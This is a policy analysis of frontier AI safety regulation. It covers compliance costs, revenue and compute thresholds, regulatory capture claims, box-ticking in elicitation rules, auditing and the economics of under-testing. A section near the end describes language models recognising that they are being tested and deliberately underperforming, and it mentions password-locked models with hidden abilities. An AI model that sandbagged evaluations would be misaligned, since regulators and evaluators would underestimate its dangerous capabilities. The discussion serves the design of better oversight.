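A rule based on one company's existing practice places almost no extra burden on that company. Karpf accuses Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting the government to require the tests and audits that Anthropic already performs. Such a requirement would make rivals that test less do more, but so would a good rule written by someone with no stake in it.

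The EU's "state of the art" standard gives incumbents a less obvious advantage. If leading developers spend heavily on better elicitation, the standard rises and other developers must meet it. The European Commission's code reduces this advantage by making scrutiny proportionate to risk and by recognising cheaper methods that achieve equal or better safety. A small developer could therefore avoid copying a large one's procedure, but it would have to show that its own method works as well.

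The code's exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model may also help incumbents more than newcomers. An established developer can compare a small update with its own previous model, which it knows well. A newcomer has no previous model and may not know enough about a competitor's model to use it as the reference. Its best option is probably an open-weight model, which it can at least inspect and run.

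### Which companies do the laws cover?

The next table shows what different hypothetical developers would have to do. Spending means total spending on AI development over three years, and the EU column shows what would apply if the developer offered its model in Europe.

| Developer | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds apps on other companies' models without training its own | No frontier duties | No frontier duties | No frontier duties |
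| 3 × 10²⁵ operations, $30 million revenue, $100 million spending | Systemic-risk duties | No frontier duties | No frontier duties |
| 2 × 10²⁶ operations, no revenue, $12 billion spending | Systemic-risk duties | Basic transparency and incident reports | Basic transparency and incident reports |
| 2 × 10²⁶ operations, $300 million revenue, $2 billion spending | Systemic-risk duties | Basic transparency and incident reports | Framework and compliance audit |
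| 2 × 10²⁶ operations, $700 million revenue, $500 million spending | Systemic-risk duties | Framework, plus an audit in Illinois from 2028 | Basic transparency and incident reports |
| 2 × 10²⁶ operations, $20 billion revenue, $15 billion spending | Systemic-risk duties | Framework, plus an audit in Illinois from 2028 | Framework, audit and licensed verifier |

Most start-ups are like the company in the top row and have no duties under these rules. Start-ups that do train models usually use fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and a revenue test exempts most of the rest from the heavier American duties.

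Some start-ups dispute that revenue thresholds spare them. Frazier (2026) reports this complaint in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* and warns that high compliance costs can favour incumbents, but gives no figures for either. The complaint could still be right, because a large customer might require a small supplier to run the same tests that the law requires of a large one, and a start-up that expects to grow may prepare early. These costs are probably well below those of full compliance, since the start-up can choose which requests to accept.

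A compute threshold protects small developers less over time because computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that cost $100 million would cost $25 million four years later. SB 1047 addressed this by adding a $100 million cost test, which the EU lacks. The code's chairs wrote its safety chapter for 5 to 15 providers but warned that there could be hundreds of models above 10²⁵ operations within a few years. Many of those models could belong to the same companies, but some would probably come from small ones.

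The chairs suggested remedies besides a higher threshold. The Commission could set up a quick way for providers to show that a model above 10²⁵ operations poses no systemic risk. It could also announce that it will enforce the duties only for risks specific to the most advanced models. Either would help a small developer whose model is well behind the frontier.

Revenue tests have the opposite weakness, because they can exempt a company that is small only in sales. King points out that a research venture could spend well over $10 billion without revenue and avoid the FRONTIER Act's strictest duties. He would classify a developer as "very large" if it met either the revenue test or the spending test. This seems right, because a company that has spent $10 billion can afford a verifier. King would also let officials lower the bill's compute threshold, which they can now only raise, and would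 cover models that score high enough on tests of dangerous abilities. That would catch an efficient developer with a dangerous model, but it would make planning harder, because a developer can estimate its compute before training but may not learn its test scores until afterwards.

### What happens near a threshold?

A company just below a threshold has a reason to stay there. Suppose that growing its revenue from $499 million to $501 million would trigger duties costing $2.1 million a year. The company would lose slightly more than it gained, even before counting the cost of producing the extra sales.

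Few successful AI companies would limit their growth for long to stay below the revenue threshold. A company whose revenue doubles every year grows from $490 million to $510 million in about three weeks. One that grows by 5% a year takes about ten months, so a slow-growing developer has more to gain from staying below the threshold. The state laws also use the previous calendar year's revenue, so a company that passes the threshold during 2027 has until January 2028 to prepare.

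Avoiding a compute threshold is easier. A developer could stop training at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations and use only 1% less compute than the 10²⁶ threshold. Lawmakers can make this less attractive by phasing in duties and counting later training. SB 1047 partly counted later training by covering fine-tuned versions of covered models if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

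### Open-weight developers

Developers that publish their models' weights range from nonprofit groups to some of the world's largest companies, so a burden on them isn't always a burden on small firms. California counts affiliates' revenue toward its $500 million threshold, which means a large company can't avoid the threshold by giving its model away. An independent open-weight developer with few sales will usually fall below the threshold.

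The industry's main statement on the subject is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), a letter of 24 July against restricting open models. It argues that open models let start-ups and universities build on advanced AI without training their own, reduce dependence on a few suppliers and help defenders find flaws. The signatories include small developers such as Arcee AI and Nous Research as well as Google, Meta and OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

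Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to prevent bans or limits on open models, so the letter is weak evidence against an elicitation minimum. It accepts that developers can't control weights after release, and it supports rigorous evaluation and public investment in shared evaluation frameworks. Some signatories also have a commercial interest in open models. Shepard (2026) notes that wider use of these models could raise sales of chips from companies such as Nvidia.

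A minimum could nevertheless cost an open-weight developer more than a closed one of the same size. Attackers can fine-tune published weights and remove the model's refusals, so evaluators have to test what the model could do after such changes. A developer that gives its model away also has less revenue to pay for this work. But the extra testing is also more valuable, because the developer can't withdraw the model if the tests missed something. A reasonable rule would let open-weight developers use shared tests and public funds without lowering the standard for a model near the frontier.

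### Evidence from data protection and audits

Nobody has measured how elicitation rules affect competition, but economists have studied comparable burdens. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, applies to companies of every size that handle Europeans' personal data. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside suppliers, such as advertising and analytics services, used by more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after enforcement began, the websites' use of these suppliers fell by 15% for EU visitors. Websites tended to keep the biggest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%. Both changes faded by the end of 2018, except among advertising suppliers.

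Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel found a larger effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, a 2022 working paper on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They estimated that the regulation drove out about a third of the apps and that new arrivals fell by half. Other changes in the store over those years may explain part of this, since the regulation affected the whole market at once and there was no clean comparison group.

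The GDPR findings apply only partly to an elicitation minimum, which would cover few companies and put no duty on their customers. The GDPR covered millions of small businesses, and websites dropped small suppliers partly to limit their own legal risk. The closest parallel would arise if the EU kept its threshold at 10²⁵ training operations while large numbers of small developers passed it.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is a closer comparison because it combined outside audits with relief for small companies. Section 404 required US-listed companies to assess their internal financial controls and have an auditor check the assessment. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2006 that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, compared with $0.13 for companies worth over $1 billion. These were total audit fees, so Section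 404 caused only part of the gap.

Regulators let companies delay compliance with Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) if outside investors held less than $75 million of their shares. In *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, published in 2010, Iliev compared companies on either side of that threshold. Compliance made reported earnings more cautious but raised audit costs, and on balance it reduced the market value of small companies. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman found in 2009 that the threshold also gave companies a reason to stay small, and that some invested less and paid more cash to shareholders.

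Congress later made the exemption from the auditor's check permanent for the smallest companies. In 2025 the GAO reported that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, for companies that lost their exemption.

The audit evidence supports the claim that fixed costs burden small companies more, and that thresholds can discourage growth. The size of the effect may be different for frontier AI developers. A company with $75 million in shares is much smaller than one with $500 million in annual revenue, and most frontier developers grow much faster. On the other hand, auditors of financial controls follow long-established methods, while elicitation is new and its cost could rise quickly as models take on longer tasks.

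### The accusation of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies bend regulation to serve themselves instead of the public. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never approved a new major airline. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that Amodei's proposals carry the same danger as letting drug companies design an approval process so costly that no cheap generic drug could pass it.

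The investor David Sacks has pressed this accusation hardest. In October 2025, when he was the White House's AI adviser, he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in August 2026 he predicted long queues for testing and a handicap against China. Fortune (2025) reported a similar charge from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who said Anthropic's warning about an AI-powered cyberattack was meant to get open-source models restricted.

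Steven Sinofsky, formerly of Microsoft, makes a more general objection that doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives. In *Steven Sinofsky* (Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), an interview published by Andreessen Horowitz, he argues that governments are rushing to regulate AI before they understand it, and that existing laws may already cover many of the risks.

Amodei replied in August 2026 that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors. He cited SB 53's exemption for companies below $500 million in revenue, and said Anthropic had advocated stricter tests for models at the frontier than for those behind it. He added that AI concentrates power mainly because it needs so much computing, with or without regulation. Kahn accepts that large companies find compliance easier, but compares AI with restaurants, arguing that San Francisco regulates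 them and still has more than 3,000, and that the public is better off with food safety rules.

Critics and supporters often argue about whether Anthropic is sincere. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thinks its leaders are sincere. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) points to possible hypocrisy on both sides, because Anthropic raises billions to build the technology it fears, and Sacks and his colleagues came from the technology industry.

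A company's motives for supporting a rule don't determine whether the rule is good or would harm its rivals. It is better to ask who would pay under the rule, who could enter the market and how much discretion officials would have. By these criteria, a testing minimum with a high revenue threshold does little to protect Anthropic from start-ups. It could hurt a large rival that has neglected testing, but a company with $5 billion in revenue can easily afford $2.1 million.

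The power to block models is a more plausible route to regulatory capture than an elicitation minimum, which a developer can satisfy by doing the work. The Civil Aeronautics Board could keep a new airline out altogether. If officials could block a model on vague grounds, large companies with good lobbyists would have an advantage that no revenue exemption could remove. Clear criteria and a right of appeal would limit that advantage.

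Anthropic's leaked draft bill also complicates the accusation. Mowshowitz (2026) criticised it from the safety side in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, and safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill in Congress. A company trying to burden its rivals with compliance costs would be unlikely to choose a weak bill. But weak rules can also serve an incumbent, especially if they override stricter state laws, so Anthropic may still have been shaping regulation to suit itself.

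### Remedies for smaller developers

Tiered requirements are the most effective remedy because they exempt most small companies from the heavier duties. The tiers should be based on compute together with revenue or spending, and should phase in the duties so that a company doesn't face them all at once. Their main drawback is that a small company can also build a dangerous model. Lawmakers could require a short set of tests for any model near the frontier, whatever its developer's revenue, and reserve audits and long reports for large companies.

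Under the EU code, simplified compliance should be possible for small and medium-sized companies, for example through exemption from some reporting. Paperwork relief helps less, because removing all the paperwork would cut the $2.1 million bill by only $281,000, or 13%. Cutting the elicitation would save more, but it would leave the public less protected from a small developer's model than from an equally capable one made by a large company.

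Shared test suites would spread a cost that each developer now pays alone. Suppose a good set of biology tests costs $3 million to build and $200,000 to run on one model. Ten developers would spend $32 million working separately, but only $5 million, or $500,000 each, if they shared the tests. The EU code encourages such sharing, and King suggests that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could supply common methods. Evaluators would have to keep some questions secret so that developers couldn't train on them. They would still have to adapt prompts and tools to each model, so sharing reduces the cost of building tests more than the cost of elicitation.

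Publicly funded evaluators could do some of that work and stop rich developers from paying to be tested first. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give CAISI early access to their models. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to King. That would pay for testing about 48 releases a year at $2.1 million each, although a public body would struggle to match developers' salaries.

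Developers could share the cost with taxpayers by paying a fee based on revenue. A fee of 0.01% would raise $6.8 million a year from a developer with $68 billion in sales and $50,000 from one with $500 million. Much of the fixed cost would then become one that rises with revenue. Evaluators could assign testing slots by risk and order of application, so that a small developer with a finished model wouldn't have to outbid a large one.

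## Would a minimum turn evaluation into box-ticking?

Sharing the cost of testing fairly achieves little if the required tests don't find anything. An elicitation minimum has to be set in terms an inspector can check, such as days, tokens or documents. It is meant to produce an accurate estimate of what a model can do, but an inspector can't tell from these quantities whether the estimate is accurate. A developer that wants to do the least it can to comply will supply the required days and tokens, and may neglect the work that makes the estimate accurate.

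Developers also gain more from careless testing than most companies do. Like a factory that skimps on a safety inspection, a developer that does a poor job of drawing out a model's dangerous abilities saves money. But the developer also gets lower scores for those abilities, which make the model easier to release.

### Equal hours, unequal results

Suppose two developers test equally capable models on the same 200 cyberattack tasks. Under good conditions, either model could complete 80 of them. Each developer uses 20 business days and 20 billion tokens, enough for ten attempts at each task with 10 million tokens per attempt.

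Developer A runs all ten attempts and copies the scores into a report, but nobody reads the records of the failures. Its model solves 30 tasks. It fails another 20 that it could have solved, because a command-line tool keeps crashing, and refuses 30 more because they look like requests to help a criminal.

Developer B makes one attempt at each task, and its staff then check what went wrong. They fix the tool, switch to a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and make the other nine attempts.

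| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Business days | 20 | 20 |
| Tokens | 20 billion | 20 billion |
| Tasks solved | 30 (15%) | 80 (40%) |

A rule requiring 20 days and 20 billion tokens would treat these programmes as equal. Developer A might even have finished its computing over a weekend and waited out the remaining days. Doubling the minimum wouldn't help, because the tool would also crash on the extra attempts.

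Lawmakers could add the missing work to the rule by requiring staff to read the records of failed attempts and use a low-refusal version of the model. The EU code already calls for engineers who can find such bugs and refusals. The added requirement would improve Developer A's result if its staff took the job seriously. But they could also skim the records and log the hours, and an inspector would struggle to tell the difference.

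### Minimums that become maximums or go out of date

A minimum can also lead developers that would have tested for longer to do less. Suppose three developers test for 10, 20 and 30 days, and a law then requires 20. The first developer doubles its testing, but the third developer's managers may ask why they are paying for ten days that the law doesn't require. If they cut testing to 20 days, the average is the same as before the law, but no model is tested for 30 days. That would be worse than having no minimum if the third developer had the most capable model.

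This danger currently looks small for outside testing. None of the nine outside evaluations in the earlier table of testing times lasted 20 business days, so a 20-day minimum would have lengthened all of them. Developers' own testing may last longer, so a low minimum could do more harm there.

Fixed numbers also go out of date. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) notes that when technology changes fast, very specific rules can be obsolete before they take effect, while vague ones leave companies unsure what to do. If a law had fixed the limit for AISI's cyber tasks at 10 million tokens, for example, a developer could have complied and still missed every task that models solved only with 50 million. A fixed total can also waste effort, because evaluators can't stop early when more attempts would add nothing.

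### Rules about means, results and management

The accounting scholar Michael Power studied the wider problem of box-ticking in *The Audit Society* (1997), a book about the spread of auditing in Britain. Auditors often can't judge the work itself, so they check the organisation's own system for controlling it. Organisations respond by producing records that are easy to audit. Power calls the resulting audits "rituals of verification", which reassure people even when the auditors have learned little.

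Power describes two ways this goes wrong. An organisation may keep the audit separate from its real work, for example when a compliance office logs testing hours that don't affect the release. Or the audit may take over the real work, with skilled testers spending time documenting old prompts instead of trying new ones. A badly designed elicitation minimum could cause either problem.

In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer offer a way to choose between rules that prescribe the means a company uses, the results it must achieve, or the planning it must do. The table applies their distinction to elicitation.

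| What the rule prescribes | Example | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Allow 50 million tokens per attempt | Companies are alike, and the regulator knows a good method |
| Results | Report a score close to the best anyone can get from the model | The regulator can measure the result |
| Management | Write, follow and update a testing plan | Companies differ, and results are hard to measure |

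Elicitation mostly fits the last row, because models and methods differ and a regulator rarely knows a model's true ability. California's law and much of the EU code take this approach. Power's criticism applies most strongly here, since an inspector may check only that a plan exists and that someone followed it.

Planning rules can nevertheless change what companies do. Lori Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, compared about 31,000 American manufacturing plants, some in states that required plans for preventing pollution. The plants that had to plan cut their releases of toxic chemicals more than the others did. But those plants also had to report their releases, which gave regulators and neighbours some idea of whether the plans worked. An elicitation plan needs a similar outside check.

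### Lessons from security certification

Computer security has decades of experience with compulsory testing. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard, accredited laboratories evaluate products such as firewalls and routers, and many government buyers require the certificate. In *SoK* (2026), Punit Suketu Patel, a former evaluator at an American laboratory, reviewed how these evaluations go wrong. Patel reports that they routinely take months to years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

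The study sorts the recurring failures into nine classes. Seven come from the vendor's decisions and two from the design of the scheme. Many delays come from the vendor's decisions. For example, a vendor may claim a feature that its product lacks, and testing stops until engineers add the feature or someone corrects the claim. A vendor may also change the software halfway through testing, which makes weeks of recorded results useless.

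Vendors could avoid much of this by running the laboratory's tests first, since the scheme publishes them. AI developers could likewise prepare working tools and a low-refusal version before a testing period begins. But evaluators would still have to keep some questions secret.

Patel also found that laboratories test most thoroughly where testing is easiest. For example, a network device may have to both accept connections from other machines and start its own. Evaluators can test the first role with their usual tools but may have to improvise to test the second, and the certificate records the same pass for both. If a rule counted days of testing, AI evaluators would be similarly tempted to spend them on short biology questions instead of a long simulated attack that keeps breaking down.

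The closest parallel to elicitation is the search for unknown security flaws. Evaluators look through public sources for known weaknesses, then try to exploit whatever seems relevant, as an attacker with basic skills might. They can't follow a checklist to find a flaw that nobody has described. Their success depends on their skill, curiosity and remaining time, and the vendor chooses the laboratory. Researchers later defeated one certified card terminal by pushing a paperclip through a small hole in its case. Researchers also found a serious flaw, known as ROCA, in chips certified at high assurance levels, so even stricter testing didn't guarantee that evaluators would find serious flaws.

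The scheme's other built-in problem is that a certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration. Customers must choose between running the certified version with a known flaw and installing a security update that the certificate doesn't cover. AI developers also update models and connect them to new tools after release, so a certificate of thorough elicitation could go out of date within weeks.

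The prescribed tests do catch some real faults. A laboratory that tries each encryption option will notice if a document lists twelve and the device offers nine. Searching for known flaws also helps if the vendor discloses which components it used. Similarly, a minimum for elicitation could catch the crudest under-testing, such as asking each question once with no tools, while doing much less to uncover an ability that nobody expects.

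The study is good evidence of how box-ticking arises, but it gives no failure rates, and Patel's own experience comes from one laboratory between 2019 and 2021. It is therefore weak evidence of how common box-ticking would be in AI.

### What AI developers promise and report

Vague rules also encourage minimal effort, and AI developers' documents offer some evidence of this. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, took one model from each of eight developers and compared the reported testing with the EU code's standard for elicitation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described methods that matched at least some of the code's examples. The 2025 comparison lists "Not Mentioned" for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

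The three that reported their methods gave different amounts of detail. Anthropic said it allowed five attempts at long virology questions, rewrote prompts after studying failures, and tested versions trained not to refuse. OpenAI reported 12 attempts at each of its hacking challenges. It also said it used special training, scaffolds and prompting where relevant, but didn't specify which evaluations used which method, so readers can't tell whether the biology tests used the same methods as the cyber tests.

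Google DeepMind's entry shows how an honestly reported total can still mislead. For tests of machine-learning research, it lists 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours, and each set totals about 32 hours. A rule that counted only hours would treat the two sets as equal, although many short attempts might reveal an ability that a few long ones missed, or the reverse.

The comparison covers only what developers reported, and some that reported nothing may have tested well. Two of the models, DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4, also came out before the code existed. The lack of reporting is still a problem, because an outsider can't tell a developer that tested well but didn't report it from one that did little testing.

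Developers' promises show a similar range. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' published safety policies on 65 criteria. Overall scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 90% for explaining why its elicitation methods were thorough enough, while five companies scored zero. A company that adopted the best practice among the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54% overall, so developers could improve substantially without devising new practices.

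The graders warn that these scores measure whether a policy contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is any good. A company could raise its score by adding well-written paragraphs. It could also break its commitments. According to the study, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its policy to share evaluation results.

The two comparisons sometimes differ. Meta scored 21% overall for its policy and Google DeepMind 20%, yet Google DeepMind reported detailed elicitation methods and Meta reported none. Both comparisons can be right, because a company's policy is separate from the testing it reports. A regulator that judged testing by the quality of the policy would have learned little about what either company did with its model.

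### The targets the EU dropped

An earlier draft of the EU code included numerical targets for elicitation, but these were later dropped. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) proposed "key performance indicators", numerical targets that would show whether developers were keeping their commitments. For the most serious risks, engineering hours spent on elicitation were to reach 75% of those spent on the developer's largest non-safety project. For lower risks, the target was 33%.

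The draft didn't make clear whether to compare elicitation with all the hours spent on the other project or only with those spent getting good performance out of the model. If only the latter count, a developer whose engineers spent 4,000 hours getting the most out of a coding model would have to spend 3,000 hours on its most serious safety tests. This is cleverer than a fixed number because the requirement rises whenever the developer puts more effort into its commercial work.

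The target would also have been easy to game. If the developer had split its coding work into two projects of 2,000 hours each, its safety requirement would have fallen from 3,000 hours to 1,500. It could also have counted routine repairs as elicitation.

Another target was flawed because it could reward developers for testing less. The draft called for at least 80% of the evaluations used as evidence for the highest risks to be state of the art. A developer with six such evaluations out of ten would score 60% and fail. If it dropped three of the four that weren't state of the art, it would score 86% and pass.

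The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removed the indicators, strengthened the reporting duties and told readers not to expect indicators in the final version. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, noted that the drafters had moved some of the copyright indicators into the main text. The draft did not keep numerical targets for elicitation.

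Worry about box-ticking may have influenced the decision. Both drafts state that the code should avoid unnecessary proxy measures, and engineering hours are a proxy for good elicitation. Lobbying may also have influenced it. According to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions*, two campaign groups reported that large technology companies had pressed the Commission to weaken the code. No developer ever worked under the targets, so nobody knows whether the targets would have improved testing.

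Some of the complaints about proxies were reasonable, whatever the motive. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to listing qualifications such as a PhD for evaluation teams. It argued that no accepted standard showed that these qualifications make a good evaluator, and that engineers with other backgrounds often run the tests. It also wanted outside assessment to be optional, which would have removed one of the better safeguards against box-ticking by developers.

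### Models that suspect a test

Extra hours of testing reveal little if a model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. *The Law of the Test* (Coglianese and Nash, 2017) examines a similar case, in which Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution while it lasted. Regulators got the wrong answer even though they were measuring the result they cared about.

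Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to recognise emissions tests, but a language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because test tasks often look artificial. If the model then performs worse than it could, repeated attempts may all fail for the same reason.

Suppose a model can do a task in 5% of attempts, but there is a 50% chance that the test's setting makes it hold back every time. Without that risk, 59 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success. With it, the chance is about 48%, and more attempts cannot raise it above 50%. The evaluator would do better to make the setting more realistic, fine-tune the model on good examples, or look inside the model for signs that it is holding back.

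Outside evaluators often can't do the last two because they lack the necessary access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "black-box" access, in which testers see only the model's outputs and sometimes its reasoning, from "white-box" access, which lets them examine and retrain the model. The EU code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Twenty days of black-box access could therefore satisfy a minimum-time rule without giving evaluators the access they need.

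### How well does a "state of the art" standard work?

A "state of the art" standard avoids the main weakness of a fixed number because the duty changes as methods improve. Soder and Prović explain that the AI Act used broad language for this reason and the code then supplied detail faster than Europe's standards bodies could have. A developer that relied on last year's token limit would have to explain why it was still enough.

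Enforcing the standard is harder. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* defined state-of-the-art elicitation as matching the best-known combination of techniques for the model or comparable ones, including techniques that developers use internally. A regulator would therefore need to know which techniques the leading companies keep private. For evaluation methods more generally, the draft's standard was what most AI safety researchers would accept, but a regulator can't survey them before every release.

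The standard therefore depends on officials who understand elicitation well enough to challenge a developer. If the AI Office lacks them, companies will probably do whatever it last accepted, and the flexible standard will work much like a fixed one.

The case for a minimum amount of time is stronger than the box-ticking objection implies, because evaluators need time to do good work. Charnock and colleagues point out that longer periods let evaluators design tests for the particular model, repair them and run them again. Developer B's staff could not have read the failures and fixed the tools in an afternoon. A careless team may still do poor work under a time minimum, but the minimum stops a developer from giving a careful team too little time.

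### Checking the result

Regulators can reduce box-ticking by checking whether the reported score is close to what the model can do. In the earlier example, Developer A's report lists 170 failed tasks, 50 of which its model could have done. If an auditor picked ten of the failures at random, there would be a 97% chance that the model could do at least one of them. The auditor could repeat the ten with working tools and a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and a success would be a reason to examine the rest.

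The law could go further and reward outsiders for beating a developer's score. For example, if an independent team got a success rate more than ten percentage points higher, the developer would have to repeat its evaluation before release. Developers would then want to find their models' abilities before someone else did. The outside team must not train the model on the answers, because that would raise the score without revealing an ability the model already had. It would also need access as good as the developer's, or its failure to beat the score would prove little.

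Outside checks work only if the evaluators can report what they find. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave all 12 companies a score of zero on whether they commit to letting outside evaluators write their reports without interference or suppression. A rule could fix this by requiring that results go straight to the regulator.

Publishing the methods would help auditors decide where to look. A useful report would give the token limit, the number of attempts, the tools, the model version and the share of failures that staff read. In Developer A's report, that share would be zero. A developer could still exaggerate, but an auditor could check its specific claims against its records.

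Audits can also become box-ticking. Anthropic's policy at the time of the December 2025 scoring provided for outside reviews about once a year, but these covered only whether the company had followed its procedures. Developer A would pass such a review if its procedure called for 20 days of testing. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to choose their own measures instead of only confirming the company's, and to protect those measures against gaming. They also propose a body that checks auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, and rules to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise" without such precautions.

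A regulator could also test the evaluators directly. American medical laboratories must analyse samples whose contents they don't know, and those that get too many wrong can lose the right to run the test. An AI regulator could similarly give evaluators a model with a hidden ability, like the password-protected ones in *The Elicitation Game*. A team that failed to find the ability would have to improve its methods before its negative results counted for much. Evaluators might take more care if they know they are being graded, so the regulator should mix these models in with ordinary work where it can.

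These checks need not cost much. Ten attempts at each of ten tasks, with 10 million tokens per attempt, would use a billion tokens and cost $5,000 at $5 per million. Two outside experts working for five days at $3,000 a day would add $30,000. The $35,000 total is less than 2% of the generous estimate of $2.1 million for testing. Finding the experts would be harder than paying them, since they would need to be at least as good at elicitation as the developer's own staff.

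## What does under-testing cost, and who pays?

Outside checks can show whether a developer's testing was any good, but lawmakers also have to decide how much testing is worth requiring. That depends on how much harm a missed danger would cause and how much of that harm would fall on the developer.

### A model of the developer's choice

Suppose a developer is deciding how many days to test a new model. Its decision depends on four quantities:

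- *T*(*e*): the cost of *e* days of testing, including revenue lost to delay
- *p*(*e*): the chance that the model causes a disaster after *e* days of testing
- *H*: the harm the disaster would do
- *s*: the share of that harm the developer would bear, for example through compensation and lost customers

The developer minimises its own costs, while society would want to minimise everyone's:

developer's cost = *T*(*e*) + *s* × *p*(*e*) × *H*

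society's cost = *T*(*e*) + *p*(*e*) × *H*

Each day of testing makes a disaster less likely, because evaluators may find the danger and the developer may then fix it. The developer stops when another day would cost more than its own share of the harm that day would prevent. The best stopping point for society is when another day would cost more than all the harm it would prevent. If the developer's share, *s*, is less than one, the developer tests too little, even if it estimates the danger honestly.

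In the next example, an untested model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and every ten business days of testing halve that chance. Each day of testing costs $13 million, a tenth of what a two-week delay cost a large developer in the earlier illustration. The first day prevents about $67 million of expected harm, and each later day prevents a little less than the one before.

| Developer's share of the harm | Days it chooses to test | Cost of testing | Expected harm that remains | Total cost to society |
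|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24 | $312 million | $189 million | $501 million |
| 50% | 14 | $182 million | $379 million | $561 million |
| 25% | 4 | $52 million | $758 million | $810 million |
| 10% | 0 | $0 | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |

A developer that bears a quarter of the harm saves $260 million by testing for 4 days instead of 24. Expected harm rises by $569 million, of which the developer bears $142 million. The developer therefore has a net gain of $118 million, while others bear the remaining $427 million in expected harm.

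The developer would probably pay only a small share of the cost of the worst disasters. A company with $50 billion in assets can pay for at most 5% of $1 trillion in harm. Victims may also never learn which model an attacker used. If investigators traced the harm to the model 40% of the time, and the developer then paid for half of it, the developer would pay for 20% of the harm on average.

The model leaves out what users lose when a release is late, which weakens the case that developers test too little. The developer counts only the part of that loss that users would have paid for. If each day of delay also cost users $13 million in benefits, the best testing time for society in the example would be 14 days instead of 24. A developer bearing half the harm would also choose 14 days. A developer therefore tests too little when its share of the harm is smaller than its share of the cost of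 delay. That is likely for a catastrophe, but much less certain for small harms that mostly affect the developer's own customers.

### Competition makes the gap larger

Suppose two companies finish similar models on the same day. Each can test thoroughly, or test lightly and launch two weeks earlier. A company that launches first takes $100 million of profit from its rival. Light testing adds $200 million of expected harm per model, of which the company bears $40 million. The table shows one company's gain or loss compared with the case where both test thoroughly.

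| | Rival tests thoroughly | Rival tests lightly |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests thoroughly | $0 | −$100 million |
| Company tests lightly | +$60 million | −$40 million |

Light testing is the better choice for the company whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both test lightly, launch together and end up $40 million worse off than if both had tested thoroughly. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Other people bear the remaining $320 million of expected harm from the two models.

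A testing minimum that bound both companies would leave each $40 million better off, which is one reason a developer might sincerely want regulation. The minimum would work less well if a third company that the law didn't cover could launch early and take customers from both.

Competition could also reward careful testing if customers valued it. If the early launcher could take only $30 million from a careful rival, light testing would no longer be profitable. Business customers with sensitive data might value careful testing, but they would need to know how well each developer had tested. The reported cuts in testing time from months to days suggest that speed has mattered more, although developers may also have become more efficient.

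### How much does light testing miss?

AISI has measured some of the largest gaps between light and heavy testing. In its cyber tasks, a model must find a hidden piece of information by exploiting a weakness in a computer system. AISI calculates each model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. AISI says it timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

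AISI found that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the estimated time horizon at the current frontier from about 2 hours to 14. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. AISI knows that testing with its standard limit of 2.5 million tokens understates what models can do, but keeps the limit so that results remain comparable over time. A developer that relied on a similar limit to decide whether a model was safe would badly underestimate the model's capabilities.

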